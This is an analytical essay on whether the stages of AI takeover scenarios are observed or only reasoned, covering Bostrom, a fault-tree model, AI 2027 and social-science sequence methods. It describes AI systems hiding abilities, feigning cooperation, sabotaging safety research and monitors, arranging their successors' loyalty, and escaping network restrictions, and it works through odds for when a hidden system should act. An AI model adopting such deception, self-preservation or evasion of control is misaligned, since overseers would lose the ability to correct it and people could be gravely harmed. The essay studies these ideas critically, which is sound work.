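# Staged AI takeover scenarios: is the order of their stages observed or only reasoned?

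## What a staged AI takeover scenario is

A staged AI takeover scenario is an account of how people could lose control of the world to artificial intelligence (AI) through a series of steps. In a typical one, AI systems first do routine work, then research on AI itself, then much of the decision-making in companies and governments. At some point, people can no longer take back any of these roles. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an early version, and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes one almost month by month. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought a slower variant to a general audience in October 2026.

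These accounts disagree about a great deal, but they all put events in an order, and that order is much of what makes them persuasive. Readers who accept that the early steps are already happening tend to expect the last one to follow. Whether they are right to expect it depends on whether anyone has observed one step causing the next or the order only seems reasonable.

### Takeover, disempowerment and stages

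An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems, not humans, hold the power to decide what happens to the world. *Disempowerment* is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and it can happen whether or not any AI system seeks power. A takeover disempowers everyone, but people can also be disempowered without one. For example, a few company owners with perfectly obedient machines could make all the decisions themselves and leave the rest of humanity with no bargaining power.

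Official documents tend to speak of *loss of control*, but they define it differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, applies the phrase in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) to any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that evades its operators for one afternoon would meet the first definition but not the second. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a scale that runs from *deviation* (little harm, easy to interrupt) through *bounded* loss of control (serious harm that people can still interrupt) to *strict* loss of control (serious harm that they can hardly interrupt). Only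 the strict kind comes near a takeover. Because the scale measures severity, it can't show whether the milder kinds are steps toward a takeover or just accidents.

A *stage* is a state of affairs that a scenario places between two others. A *transition* is the change from one stage to the next. The claim that a transition will happen is different from the claim that either stage will occur, but the two are easy to confuse.

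AI could come to write most of a laboratory's code and later control the laboratory without the first change causing the second. Human engineers might review every line of the code while the board of directors, for unrelated reasons, lets a model set the research budget and then decide everything else. Better models might also bring about both changes separately. But the first change would help cause the second if engineers gradually stopped understanding the code and so lost the ability to check or replace the systems that maintain it.

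### Agents and misaligned goals

Most of these scenarios are about *AI agents*. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) distinguishes agents, which carry out tasks independently on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which respond to a question or instruction. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program can open files, run tests, look things up and try again if the fix fails.

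*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as *aligned* to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and *misaligned* if it pursues others. A system can be misaligned without malice or consciousness. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out its goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways training can go wrong. First, it may reward something that poorly matches what the developers wanted. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers more correct. Second, a model may learn the wrong goal even when the training rewards what the developers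 wanted. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

Neither failure threatens human control of the world. The worry about takeover comes from a further argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with nearly any goal has some reason to seek them. Even then, Uuk and colleagues point out, sufficient safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control.

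Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names three conditions that together could lead people to lose control of an AI system: it has a misaligned goal, it is able to act on that goal, and its environment allows it to do so. In Bengio's judgement, all three came together in the summer of 2026. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The three conditions have to hold at the same time, but they can arise in any order. A staged scenario adds the claim that some of them arise first and help to bring about the rest.

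### Decisive and accumulative pathways

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two pathways to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Much of the later discussion uses this distinction. On the *decisive* pathway, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a seizure of power by a system far more capable than people. On the *accumulative* pathway, smaller harms build up and weaken institutions, markets and social trust, until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with the way individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a large effect.

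When a scenario leads to a seizure of power, the earlier stages are preparation. The system has to acquire abilities, access or allies, and everything before the seizure might in principle be invisible. On the accumulative pathway, the stages are themselves the damage, and they need not end in a takeover, because a civilisation can collapse without machines coming to run it.

This distinction only loosely matches another common one, between *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. For example, a system could work against its overseers for years, or a government could hand its decisions to AI within a week of a crisis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both the active and passive kinds as loss of control.

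### Three meanings of "gradual"

Writers who call an AI takeover gradual may mean any of three things.

They may mean that AI capability grows slowly and in increments, with no sudden leap from roughly human ability to something far beyond it.

A staged AI takeover scenario may describe a slow loss of human influence. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use "gradual disempowerment" for a process in which AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose influence over those systems as they participate less in them.

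Or they may mean a slow build-up before a sudden seizure of power. The interviewer in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt gradually and then suddenly.

AI capability, the handover of decisions to AI and the final takeover can each move at a different speed. Capability could leap ahead in a year while ministries and firms take decades to hand over their decisions. It could also grow slowly for decades and end in a coup that takes an afternoon. Yet the literature often groups these kinds of speed together. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), for instance, puts gradual disempowerment and the accumulative pathway under the single heading of speed, although the accumulative pathway ends at a trigger point and gradual disempowerment doesn't need one. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual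 AI Disempowerment*, describes a route with "no single dramatic moment" in which companies and parties adopt AI managers and strategists for fear of losing to rivals who do. In this version, the AI systems also grab resources and power for themselves, so the route involves more than a slow loss of influence.

The ambiguity matters because evidence for one meaning is easily taken as evidence for another. Steady progress on tests of ability supports the idea that capability grows slowly, but it isn't evidence about how quickly people lose influence or whether the process ends in a seizure of power.

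### What varies between scenarios

A 2021 comparison covered seven prominent takeover scenarios, most of them by the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Daniel Kokotajlo. All seven involve highly capable agents whose goals people would not endorse, but they otherwise differ.

| Scenario | Growth in capability | Number of AI systems | What the systems pursue | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
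| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | A mistaken or arbitrary goal, with influence as a means | The system's explosive growth in intelligence |
| Flash economy | Jump within months | Several | Output in their own industries | About the second year, when human opposition becomes futile |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Incremental | Many | Measured targets, such as fewer reported crimes | No definite point |
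| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Incremental | Many | A world that looks good to human judges | When systems can take control without human measurements showing it |
| Production web | Incremental | Many | Output | When humans can no longer stop them using up vital resources |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Incremental | Many | Arbitrary goals, with influence as a means | A crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack |
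| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage | Fast, without a jump | Many, then one dominant | Goals misaligned to varying degrees | When one system outgrows all its rivals |

Power-seeking is central to some of these scenarios and nearly absent from others. In the first part of "What failure looks like", AI systems gradually gain influence because they are good at meeting the targets people gave them. In the second part, the systems seek influence for their own purposes and obey early on because disobedience would get them shut down.

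That difference determines how early the danger becomes visible. Systems with crude goals cause visible accidents. In one example from the comparison, a factory's AI colludes with the AI auditing it and reports an excellent quarter when the factory had no revenue. People notice and tighten the checks. Systems that behave well until they are strong enough not to need to give few or no such warnings. The second part of "What failure looks like" therefore includes a long stretch in which widely used AI systems behave well, which is also what people would see if alignment had worked. If the underlying problem is hard, a competent patch prevents the small accident but leaves the large one for later, when the systems are more powerful.

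Scenarios that include visible accidents need an explanation for why people carry on to the next stage after seeing the danger. The usual explanation is competition, because firms and states that stop will lose to those that do not. The more alarming the accidents, the stronger the competition has to be, and the 2021 comparison acknowledges that some of the stories need pressures of unprecedented strength. These scenarios therefore assume that competition will push people from one stage to the next, and that assumption can be wrong even if every stage is realistic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a similar objection to the slower accounts, arguing that they leave out negative feedback (reactions, such as public resistance, that slow or reverse the process causing them). With such reactions, events may branch, turn back or jump.

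Specialists have not settled on one sequence either. Around the time of the comparison, a survey asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave a probability of 16% to brain-in-a-box scenarios, 18% to the first part of "What failure looks like" and 16% to the second. They assigned the rest to war, misuse and other routes.

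### Why the order matters

If the laboratory's engineers are losing control because they no longer understand the code, the share of code that AI writes is a warning sign, and requiring humans to review and understand critical code would interrupt the process. If better models are separately causing both the rise in AI-written code and the loss of control, that share may still be a decent measure of how far things have gone, but limiting it would cost money without protecting anyone. If the danger comes from the board and its budget, the share of AI-written code doesn't measure how far things have gone either.

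People who mistake a merely conceptual order for a real one can therefore become falsely alarmed, because they treat each rise in an early indicator as a step towards catastrophe. They can also be falsely reassured if they conclude that the last stage must be far off because an earlier one has not arrived. I would not assume that the second mistake is rarer among people who take the scenarios seriously.

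Policymakers already have a tool that depends on whether the order of the stages is observed or only reasoned. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels above normal operation, modelled on the methods of intelligence agencies. Level 1 is worrying behaviour that appears only in research settings. Level 2 is isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 is a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 is widespread incidents, concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Co-author Ritika Verma said in the institute's interview that the ability to change course may start to break down at Level 4, so the scale is meant to show governments when to step in.

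That advice is only as reliable as the order of the levels. The lower levels are based on recorded behaviour, but the institute concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, so the upper levels are based on reasoning. Events could also skip levels. If a company released a flawed model to hundreds of millions of people on a single day, the world could go straight from Level 1 to Level 4, and a government waiting for Level 3 would not see it before Level 4 arrived.

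The UN panel was more cautious about the 2026 incident. It separated what the agents had done from what more capable agents might do later, and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also warned that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and assessed the evidence for each property separately. They did not model how the properties interact, so their ratings help show whether each property exists, but not whether one leads to the next.

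## How to tell an observed sequence from a logical one

A writer can have any of five reasons for placing one stage before another, and some support a prediction far better than others.

### Five grounds for an order

An *observed transition* is the strongest ground for a claimed order of stages. It means that people have recorded real cases moving from the earlier stage to the later one, and that the earlier stage helped cause the later. For example, before effective HIV drugs existed, doctors followed infected patients for years and saw most of them develop AIDS. Once drugs could suppress the virus, most patients who took them did not develop AIDS, which is very strong evidence that HIV infection leads to it.

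Sometimes researchers have *observed both stages but shown no link* between them. In *Universal Patterns in Cultural Evolution* (2004), Peregrine, Ember and Ember compared 289 prehistoric societies and found only eight that had domesticated plants or animals but no pottery, so pottery looks like the earlier stage. But nobody has shown that pottery helps bring about farming, and Peregrine, Ember and Ember leave open why the two go together.

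A *historical analogy* takes its order from another case. When tractors and lorries took over the work of horses, people stopped keeping horses for work, and their number in the United States collapsed. By analogy, machines might take over human work and people might then lose standing. The decline of the horse was observed, but horses never owned land, voted or joined a trade union, and the analogy can't show whether those differences would change the outcome.

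A *logical prerequisite* has to come first because the later stage is impossible or undefined without it. For example, nobody can get divorced before getting married, and a government can't irrevocably hand its power grid over to an AI system without handing it over. Observation isn't needed to establish this order and couldn't overturn it.

Finally, an author may *assume* an order because the story needs one. In the "flash economy" scenario, human opposition becomes futile in about the second year, but neither history nor the meaning of the words implies that timing. The assumption isn't evidence for the order, though it may be reasonable, and including dates makes a story easier to criticise.

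Readers can easily mistake a logical prerequisite for an observed transition, because it never meets a counterexample.

### Why necessity does not give likelihood

If B requires A, A will come first in every case of B. For example, every divorced person was once married, but it doesn't follow that a marriage will probably end in divorce. To find out how likely divorce is, someone also has to count the marriages that last.

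Suppose, for example, that researchers visit 40 organisations and ask each one whether an AI system drafts its budget (A) and whether the organisation has reached the point where no employee can explain the budget (B).

| | Someone can explain the budget | No employee can explain it (B) |
|---|---|---|
| People draft the budget | 18 | 1 |
| An AI system drafts it (A) | 9 | 12 |

The order "A before B" fits 39 of the 40 organisations. The exception is the one whose staff lost track of the budget without AI being involved. This fit is weaker support for a scenario in which A leads to B than it appears, partly because the 39 include 18 organisations where neither has happened and nine that have only A, none of which contradicts the order. Of the 21 organisations with A, only 12 (57%) have B.

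Still, 57% is far more than the 5% (one in 19) among organisations without A, so in this survey A is a useful warning sign. But the fit of 39 out of 40 doesn't show that. Suppose a second survey again found 18 organisations with neither and one with only B, but 20 with only A and one with both. The order would still fit 39 of 40. B would occur in one of the 21 organisations with A and one of the 19 without it, about 5% either way, so knowing about A would not help predict B. A scenario with several transitions needs a figure like the 57% for each, and its overall probability falls with every transition that is less than certain.

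The wording of the questions can also settle the result in advance. If the researchers define B as "no employee can explain the budget that the AI system drafted", then B includes A. An organisation without an AI system can't have B, so the "B only" cell will be empty and the order will fit perfectly, regardless of what happens in real organisations. The same thing happens when a takeover scenario ends with people unable to take back the decisions they delegated to AI, because that stage includes the delegation.

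Another weakness is that the survey covers only one point in time. Seven of the 12 organisations with both A and B might have lost track of their budgets first, and then bought an AI system because nobody on the staff could do the job. B would then have come first in eight of the 13 organisations that have it, but the table would be the same. The table also does not show whether the nine organisations with only A are moving towards B or have been stable for ten years, and it would omit any organisation that reached B and went bankrupt. Researchers could see all of this if they followed the same organisations from the start.

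Even records over time can't rule out that something else, such as bad management, causes both A and B. A better test would be to pick some of the organisations at random, have their staff draft the budget by hand again, and see whether the staff come to understand it.

### Guttman scaling

Anthropologists have long faced the snapshot problem, because they often know which traits a society had but not when it acquired them. One of their tools is Guttman scaling, which the sociologist Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s for attitude surveys. Trochim explains it in *Guttman Scaling* with a ten-statement questionnaire. If the statements form a scale, a person who agrees with four of them agrees with the first four, so the total is enough to work out every answer.

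The procedure has four steps:

1. Record for each case whether each trait is present or absent.
2. Sort the traits from commonest to rarest, and the cases by how many traits they have. In a perfect scale, any case with a rare trait also has all the commoner ones, so the "present" entries form a staircase.
3. Count the entries that break the staircase. The *coefficient of reproducibility* is 1 minus the share of such errors.
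4. Allow for the fact that some answers are easy to guess. If 95% of cases lack a trait, always guessing "absent" gives the right answer 95% of the time. The *coefficient of scalability* measures how far the scale improves on such guesses, as a share of the greatest possible improvement.

*Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching sheet from California State University, Northridge, uses ten people's answers to five questions. The scale predicts 45 of the 50 answers correctly, so its reproducibility is 0.90. Guessing the most common answer to each question would be right 60% of the time. The scale improves on that by 30 percentage points out of a possible 40, so its scalability is 0.75. By the usual standards, which Peregrine and colleagues cite, reproducibility should exceed 0.9 and scalability should exceed 0.6.

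Both invented surveys pass easily. If the organisation with only B counts as one error among 80 entries, the first survey scores 0.99 and 0.97. The second scores 0.99 and 0.95, even though A makes no difference to the chance of B in that survey.

Two traits are too few for a serious scale. Peregrine and colleagues repeat a warning that scales with fewer than nine or ten items can reach a high reproducibility by chance. More items reduce that risk, but the scale still doesn't establish the order in which the items appeared historically. In many poor countries today, mobile phones are far more common than landlines, so a scale based on a snapshot of villages there would put mobile phones first, even though landlines are much older.

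Graves, Kobrin and Graves (1969), in *Historical Inferences from Guttman Scales*, objected to such inferences on similar grounds. They compared the inferences to the discredited "age-area" hypothesis, which inferred a custom's age from how widely it had spread. To test the point, they recorded 24 traits in 40 Mexican communities and the order in which each community had actually acquired them.

Peregrine and colleagues also checked whether their scales matched the order in which traits appeared over time. They first found a near-perfect scale of eight traits, from trade to writing, in 20 randomly chosen prehistoric societies. Because eight is a small number, they then coded 15 traits in the 289 societies and got a reproducibility of 0.968 and a scalability of 0.892. Finally, they traced when the traits appeared in eight regions, including Mesopotamia, the Nile valley and highland Peru, and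 found that most appeared in roughly the order of the scale.

This is much better evidence than a snapshot, and the three anthropologists conclude that cultural evolution has universal patterns. But metals, social classes, towns and states often appeared at about the same time, so their places on the scale are not separate steps. The regional histories also can't show how often farming villages become states. Most of these regions are well known because states arose there.

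The eight societies that had domesticated species but no pottery were all in places where archaeologists think people domesticated plants or animals independently. The usual order therefore did not hold in some of the places where farming began. Elsewhere, people may have received pottery and farming together from neighbours. An AI takeover would also be a first, with no earlier case to copy, which is a reason for caution about any order based on societies that copied others.

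### Sequential requisites analysis

Political scientists have richer data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), in which experts rate hundreds of political features in 173 countries for each year from 1900. Lindenfors, Krusell and Lindberg (2016), in *Sequential Requisites Analysis*, analyzed these ratings by adapting a method that biologists use to work out the order in which traits evolved. The method can handle features with several levels, here from 0 to 4, whereas Guttman scaling usually needs a yes or no.

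The researcher takes one feature at one level, such as a legislature that investigates the government as effectively as the scale allows, and collects every year in which any country had a legislature like that. The researcher then finds the lowest level that each other feature had in those years, ignoring the lowest 5% of observations so that a few odd cases don't decide the result. After repeating this for every feature and level, the researcher adds up each feature's minimums and orders the features from lowest total to highest. A feature with a low total comes early because it could reach its level while little else had developed.

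In the worked example, which uses eight features, legislative investigation reached its top level only where elections were at level 4, health equality was at least at level 2 and the other five features were at least at level 3. These minimum levels add up to 21. Elections reached their top level where each of the other features was only at level 1, a total of 7. This difference suggests an order, because fully free elections could exist alongside a weak legislature, but a fully effective legislature didn't exist without free elections.

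The method is stricter than Guttman scaling when applied to the first invented survey. It uses only the 13 organisations with B. One of them lacks A, and that 8% exceeds the 5% a researcher may ignore, so A would not count as a requisite even though the order fits 39 of 40. But because the method leaves out cases without B, it can't show how often A leads to B either. A hundred countries could hold free elections for a century without getting an effective legislature, and the total of 21 would stay the same.

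Lindenfors and colleagues describe requisites as patterns in the historical record, not as causes, and warn that the method can mislead when there are few observations or when nearly all cases are at the same level. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so there are no data for calculating the requisites of the last stage.

Pooling all countries and years creates another difficulty, because the pooled pattern need not match the path of any one country. An earlier paper, *Investigating Sequences in Ordinal Data* (2018), partly addressed this with graphs of actual changes from one level to another. Lindenfors and colleagues sort features by comparing them two at a time in the 2019 journal version of their method. Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Chains in episodes of democratization*, went further by looking within each of 377 periods between 1900 and 2021 in which an autocracy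 became freer. They measured how much each of 47 indicators had changed since the start of the period, and put one indicator ahead of another if it had changed more in at least 51% of the years. They then joined these pairs into chains of three or more.

An order did emerge. Freedom of association came first in 31% of the chains on average, compared with 13% by chance, while checks on the government by courts and legislatures tended to come late. An indicator can rank ahead because it changed more, not only because it changed earlier. But the order was much the same whether or not the country became a democracy, and only 36% of the periods ended in one. Morrison and colleagues see some sign that early progress on suffrage and elections is associated with success, but overall the order predicted little. We also can't assume that democratic institutions decline in the reverse of the order they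 grew in.

### Two stage theories that ran into evidence

In 1969 the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed that dying people pass through denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. This is probably the best-known stage theory outside economics. Others applied the stages to the bereaved, and doctors taught them for decades before anyone tested them.

*An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief* (Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) tested a variant of Kübler-Ross's list, with disbelief in place of denial and yearning in place of bargaining. It used interviews from the Yale Bereavement Study with 233 bereaved people in Connecticut, from one to 24 months after the death. Throughout that period, acceptance was the most common response and yearning was the strongest of the painful ones. If people moved from stage to stage, disbelief should have dominated at first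 and acceptance only at the end.

The predicted order appeared only after the researchers rescaled the five responses to compare when each one peaked. Disbelief was highest at one month, yearning at four, anger at five and depression at six, while acceptance kept rising. Dana-Farber, a cancer institute in Boston, overstated this result when it announced that the data had confirmed the stage theory, because a group's averages can peak in order even if nobody in the group goes through the stages. For example, if half of the group felt only disbelief in the first month and the other half felt only anger in the fifth, the averages would peak in the predicted order although nobody had gone from disbelief to anger.

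A second test gave the theory less support. Holland and Neimeyer (2010), in *An examination of stage theory of grief*, studied 441 young adults bereaved by natural causes and 173 bereaved by violence. How much sense people had made of the death predicted their grief much better than how long ago it happened. There were also signs that distress rose and acceptance fell as the second anniversary approached, contrary to a theory in which grief ends in acceptance.

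So a rough order of average peaks held up in one test, but the claim that people complete one stage before entering the next did not. Neither study showed that disbelief helps cause yearning, or that a person must be angry to recover. Avis, Stroebe and Schut warn in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* (2021) that inaccurate accounts of the model may leave bereaved people feeling that they are grieving incorrectly.

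The economist W. W. Rostow made a similar claim about countries in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). In his account, a traditional society acquires the preconditions for growth, "takes off", matures and reaches an age of high mass consumption. Unlike many stage theorists, Rostow gave some stages measurable criteria. During take-off, for example, investment was supposed to rise from about 5% of national income to more than 10%.

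The order wasn't fixed even in Rostow's own account, in which Canada and Australia reached high mass consumption before maturity. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that latecomers found substitutes for preconditions they lacked. Banks in Germany and the state in Russia supplied capital that British industrialists had raised in other ways. The economist Simon Kuznets found little sign of the sudden jump in investment figures for countries that had supposedly taken off.

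The causal claim has a deeper problem. Suppose a country has roads, schools and banks but its economy doesn't take off. A defender of the theory can reply that the preconditions must have been incomplete. But then the claim that the second stage leads to the third is true by definition and is no longer an observation about economies, because no country counts as having completed the second stage until it reaches the third.

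### Testing the stages of a takeover

Grief and economic growth are far easier to study than an AI takeover, because millions of people are bereaved every year and dozens of countries have industrialised. But some of the earlier transitions in takeover scenarios involve things that already happen, such as organisations handing work to AI, and researchers can study those in the same way.

Researchers can look for cases that skip a stage, as Russia did with some of Rostow's preconditions. If an organisation loses control of its decisions without first becoming dependent on AI, dependence isn't necessary for losing control. They can also look for reversals, such as a company that hands a task to AI and later takes it back. If people often leave a stage, reaching it is weak evidence that the next one will follow. Finally, they can check whether the later stage sometimes comes first, which requires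 dated records of both.

The comparison between 57% and 5% tests whether the earlier stage raises the chance of the later one. It requires cases in which the earlier stage never occurred, and cases in which it occurred and nothing followed. Scenario writers have little reason to collect either, because neither makes much of a story. But when one stage is a logical prerequisite of another, no case can skip or reorder them, so only this comparison can show whether the first is a reason to expect the second.

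## Scenarios in which an AI system seizes power in steps

No AI system has seized power over the world, so writers who describe how one might do it can't take the order of the steps from past cases. Most reason about what a capable system with its own goals would find useful, and fill the gaps with trends, analogies and judgement.

### Bostrom's four phases

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides a takeover into four phases:

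1. *Before criticality.* Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own design. At first it needs a lot of human help.
2. *Recursive self-improvement.* The system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement helps it make the next one, and it ends up far more capable than people.
3. *Covert preparation.* The system plans how to reach its long-term goals. It hides its abilities, pretends to be cooperative and quietly gathers resources.
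4. *Overt implementation.* Once the system is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly. It may attack people, or simply build over the land they live on.

The seed AI has to come first, because a system can't improve itself before it exists. But that doesn't tell us whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of generations would arrive within 24 months. If each one instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the easy improvements have already been made, the system still improves itself but there is no explosion. Bostrom thought a fast rise more likely than a slow one, but in 2014 he had no self-improving systems to measure.

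Overt implementation depends on what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". By definition, this advantage comes before every successful takeover, because a system without it would have failed. As with Rostow's preconditions for economic growth, nobody can be sure the advantage is complete until the next stage begins. The definition also sets no minimum level of ability. If the world were well defended, a system might need weapons that no human could design, but it might need very little if governments had already handed their armies to AI.

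Bostrom's case for the covert phase is an argument about incentives. Suppose a system wants something that its developers would not allow. They will retrain it or switch it off if it shows this while it is weak, but if it behaves well they will keep it running and probably give it more access. It therefore does better by cooperating until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the sudden change from cooperation to conflict the "treacherous turn".

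The argument for waiting holds only at some odds. A system might have a 2% chance of success if it acted today and an 80% chance if it waited a year. If there is a 30% risk that its developers will catch or replace it during that year, waiting gives it a 56% chance, so it should wait. But if they are 99% likely to replace it, waiting gives it less than a 1% chance, so it should act now. AI companies replace their models often, so a system that expected its successor to have different goals might well act early and fail.

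The order "hide, then act" follows if the system has long-term goals, understands its situation, expects to grow stronger and can keep up the pretence. A system much weaker than a superintelligence could meet these conditions and start hiding before it had improved itself at all. The covert phase would then come earlier than Bostrom places it.

Real cases could in principle confirm Bostrom's order of stages, but an AI system that successfully hides its aims leaves no record of doing so until the hiding ends. Until then, it behaves the same way as a system with no hidden aims, so a model's good behaviour isn't evidence for or against the order. Researchers can test parts of the argument in the laboratory, such as whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

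### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) begins with a sequence much like Bostrom's. People create a seed AI, it improves itself, and the result is one or more superintelligent systems. These gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to cause a global catastrophe. The AI takeover therefore happens before the last step. Barrett and Baum assume for the model that humanity's loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe, but they don't commit to that view.

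They then turn the sequence into a *fault tree*, a diagram engineers use to study how systems such as nuclear power stations could fail. The engineer writes the disaster at the top and works downwards, asking what would have to be true for it to happen. The conditions are joined by AND gates, where all of them must be true, or OR gates, where any one is enough. For example, a reactor might lose its cooling if the main pump fails AND the backup pump fails. The backup might fail because its generator doesn't start OR because the fuel has run out.

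In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- people create a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Further branches show how some of these conditions could arise. For instance, a seed AI might have a new design or be a software copy of a human brain. To make the copy, researchers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form, and run it as a simulation.

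A fault tree does not show the order in which its conditions occur. Copying a brain, for example, requires making a scan before translating it, but the AND gate joining these steps would look the same if they could happen in any order. The six conditions are therefore an unordered checklist. They look like a story because readers already have the five-step sequence in mind.

The gates also don't show whether one condition makes another more likely, which can greatly change the result. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 1.6%. If they always occurred together, it would be 50%. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain, but their text does mention one link between conditions. An early seed AI might improve itself more slowly and so be easier to contain, but its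 designers would have had less time to make its goals safe. Creating a seed AI early would make one condition less likely and another more likely, and no gate in the tree can represent that.

The model's causal arrows run from five possible safeguards, such as boards that review risky research, to the conditions those safeguards might prevent. The arrows represent claims about what could stop a catastrophe, not claims that one stage causes the next.

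Even the gates are partly guesses. Barrett and Baum label two of them "AND/OR?" because it isn't clear whether safe goals require several measures or only one. They also describe containment inconsistently. In one sentence, it fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the resulting superintelligence isn't contained, but in the next, both must happen. With "or", containment could count as having failed even if the superintelligence remained securely contained.

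The missing order matters little for choosing safeguards, because if a catastrophe really needs all six conditions, preventing any one of them is enough. But the tree gives no reason to conclude that the other five conditions will follow once people have built a seed AI.

### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story with dates, numbers and characters rather than a set of general phases. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to help build the next, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

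| Model | Date in the story | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with no AI help | State of human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Researchers catch it flattering them and, in rigged demonstrations, hiding failures |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Tests suggest it might survive and copy itself if it escaped |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 times by June | People need several days to check one day of its work |
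| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | Agent-3, which monitors it, can't understand its internal language |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Not stated | It sabotages the monitoring system, which it largely designed |

OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. By June, most of the company's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. Some don't realise this and get in the way.

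Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty. It doesn't try to escape. OpenBrain has asked it to help design its successor, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. It would then lose little by being replaced, because it would have chosen its successor's goals.

The company then catches Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Other tools show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives no reason to. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the press, the government and the company set up a joint committee to decide what to do.

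In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its successor, Agent-5, becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems persuade their governments to build up their militaries and to open special economic zones full of robot factories. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AI systems' goals. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

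In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds new models that reason in readable English, and the later ones are aligned. Humans stay in control, though a small committee of executives and officials holds most of that control. In China, the misaligned DeepCent-2 betrays its own government and makes a deal with the American AI.

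Only two votes separate the endings, so even within the story, a company that has mostly lost oversight of its AI does not have to lose control of it for good. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that Agent-4's scheming might very plausibly have gone unnoticed, in which case there would have been no vote.

### How its authors chose what happens next

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They call their task "impossible" and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war.

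AI 2027 did not aim for any particular outcome in its race ending, which is a point in that ending's favour because its steps did not have to be chosen to lead to extinction. The slowdown ending was meant to turn out well and was harder to write, so some of its events come where they do because the story needed them there.

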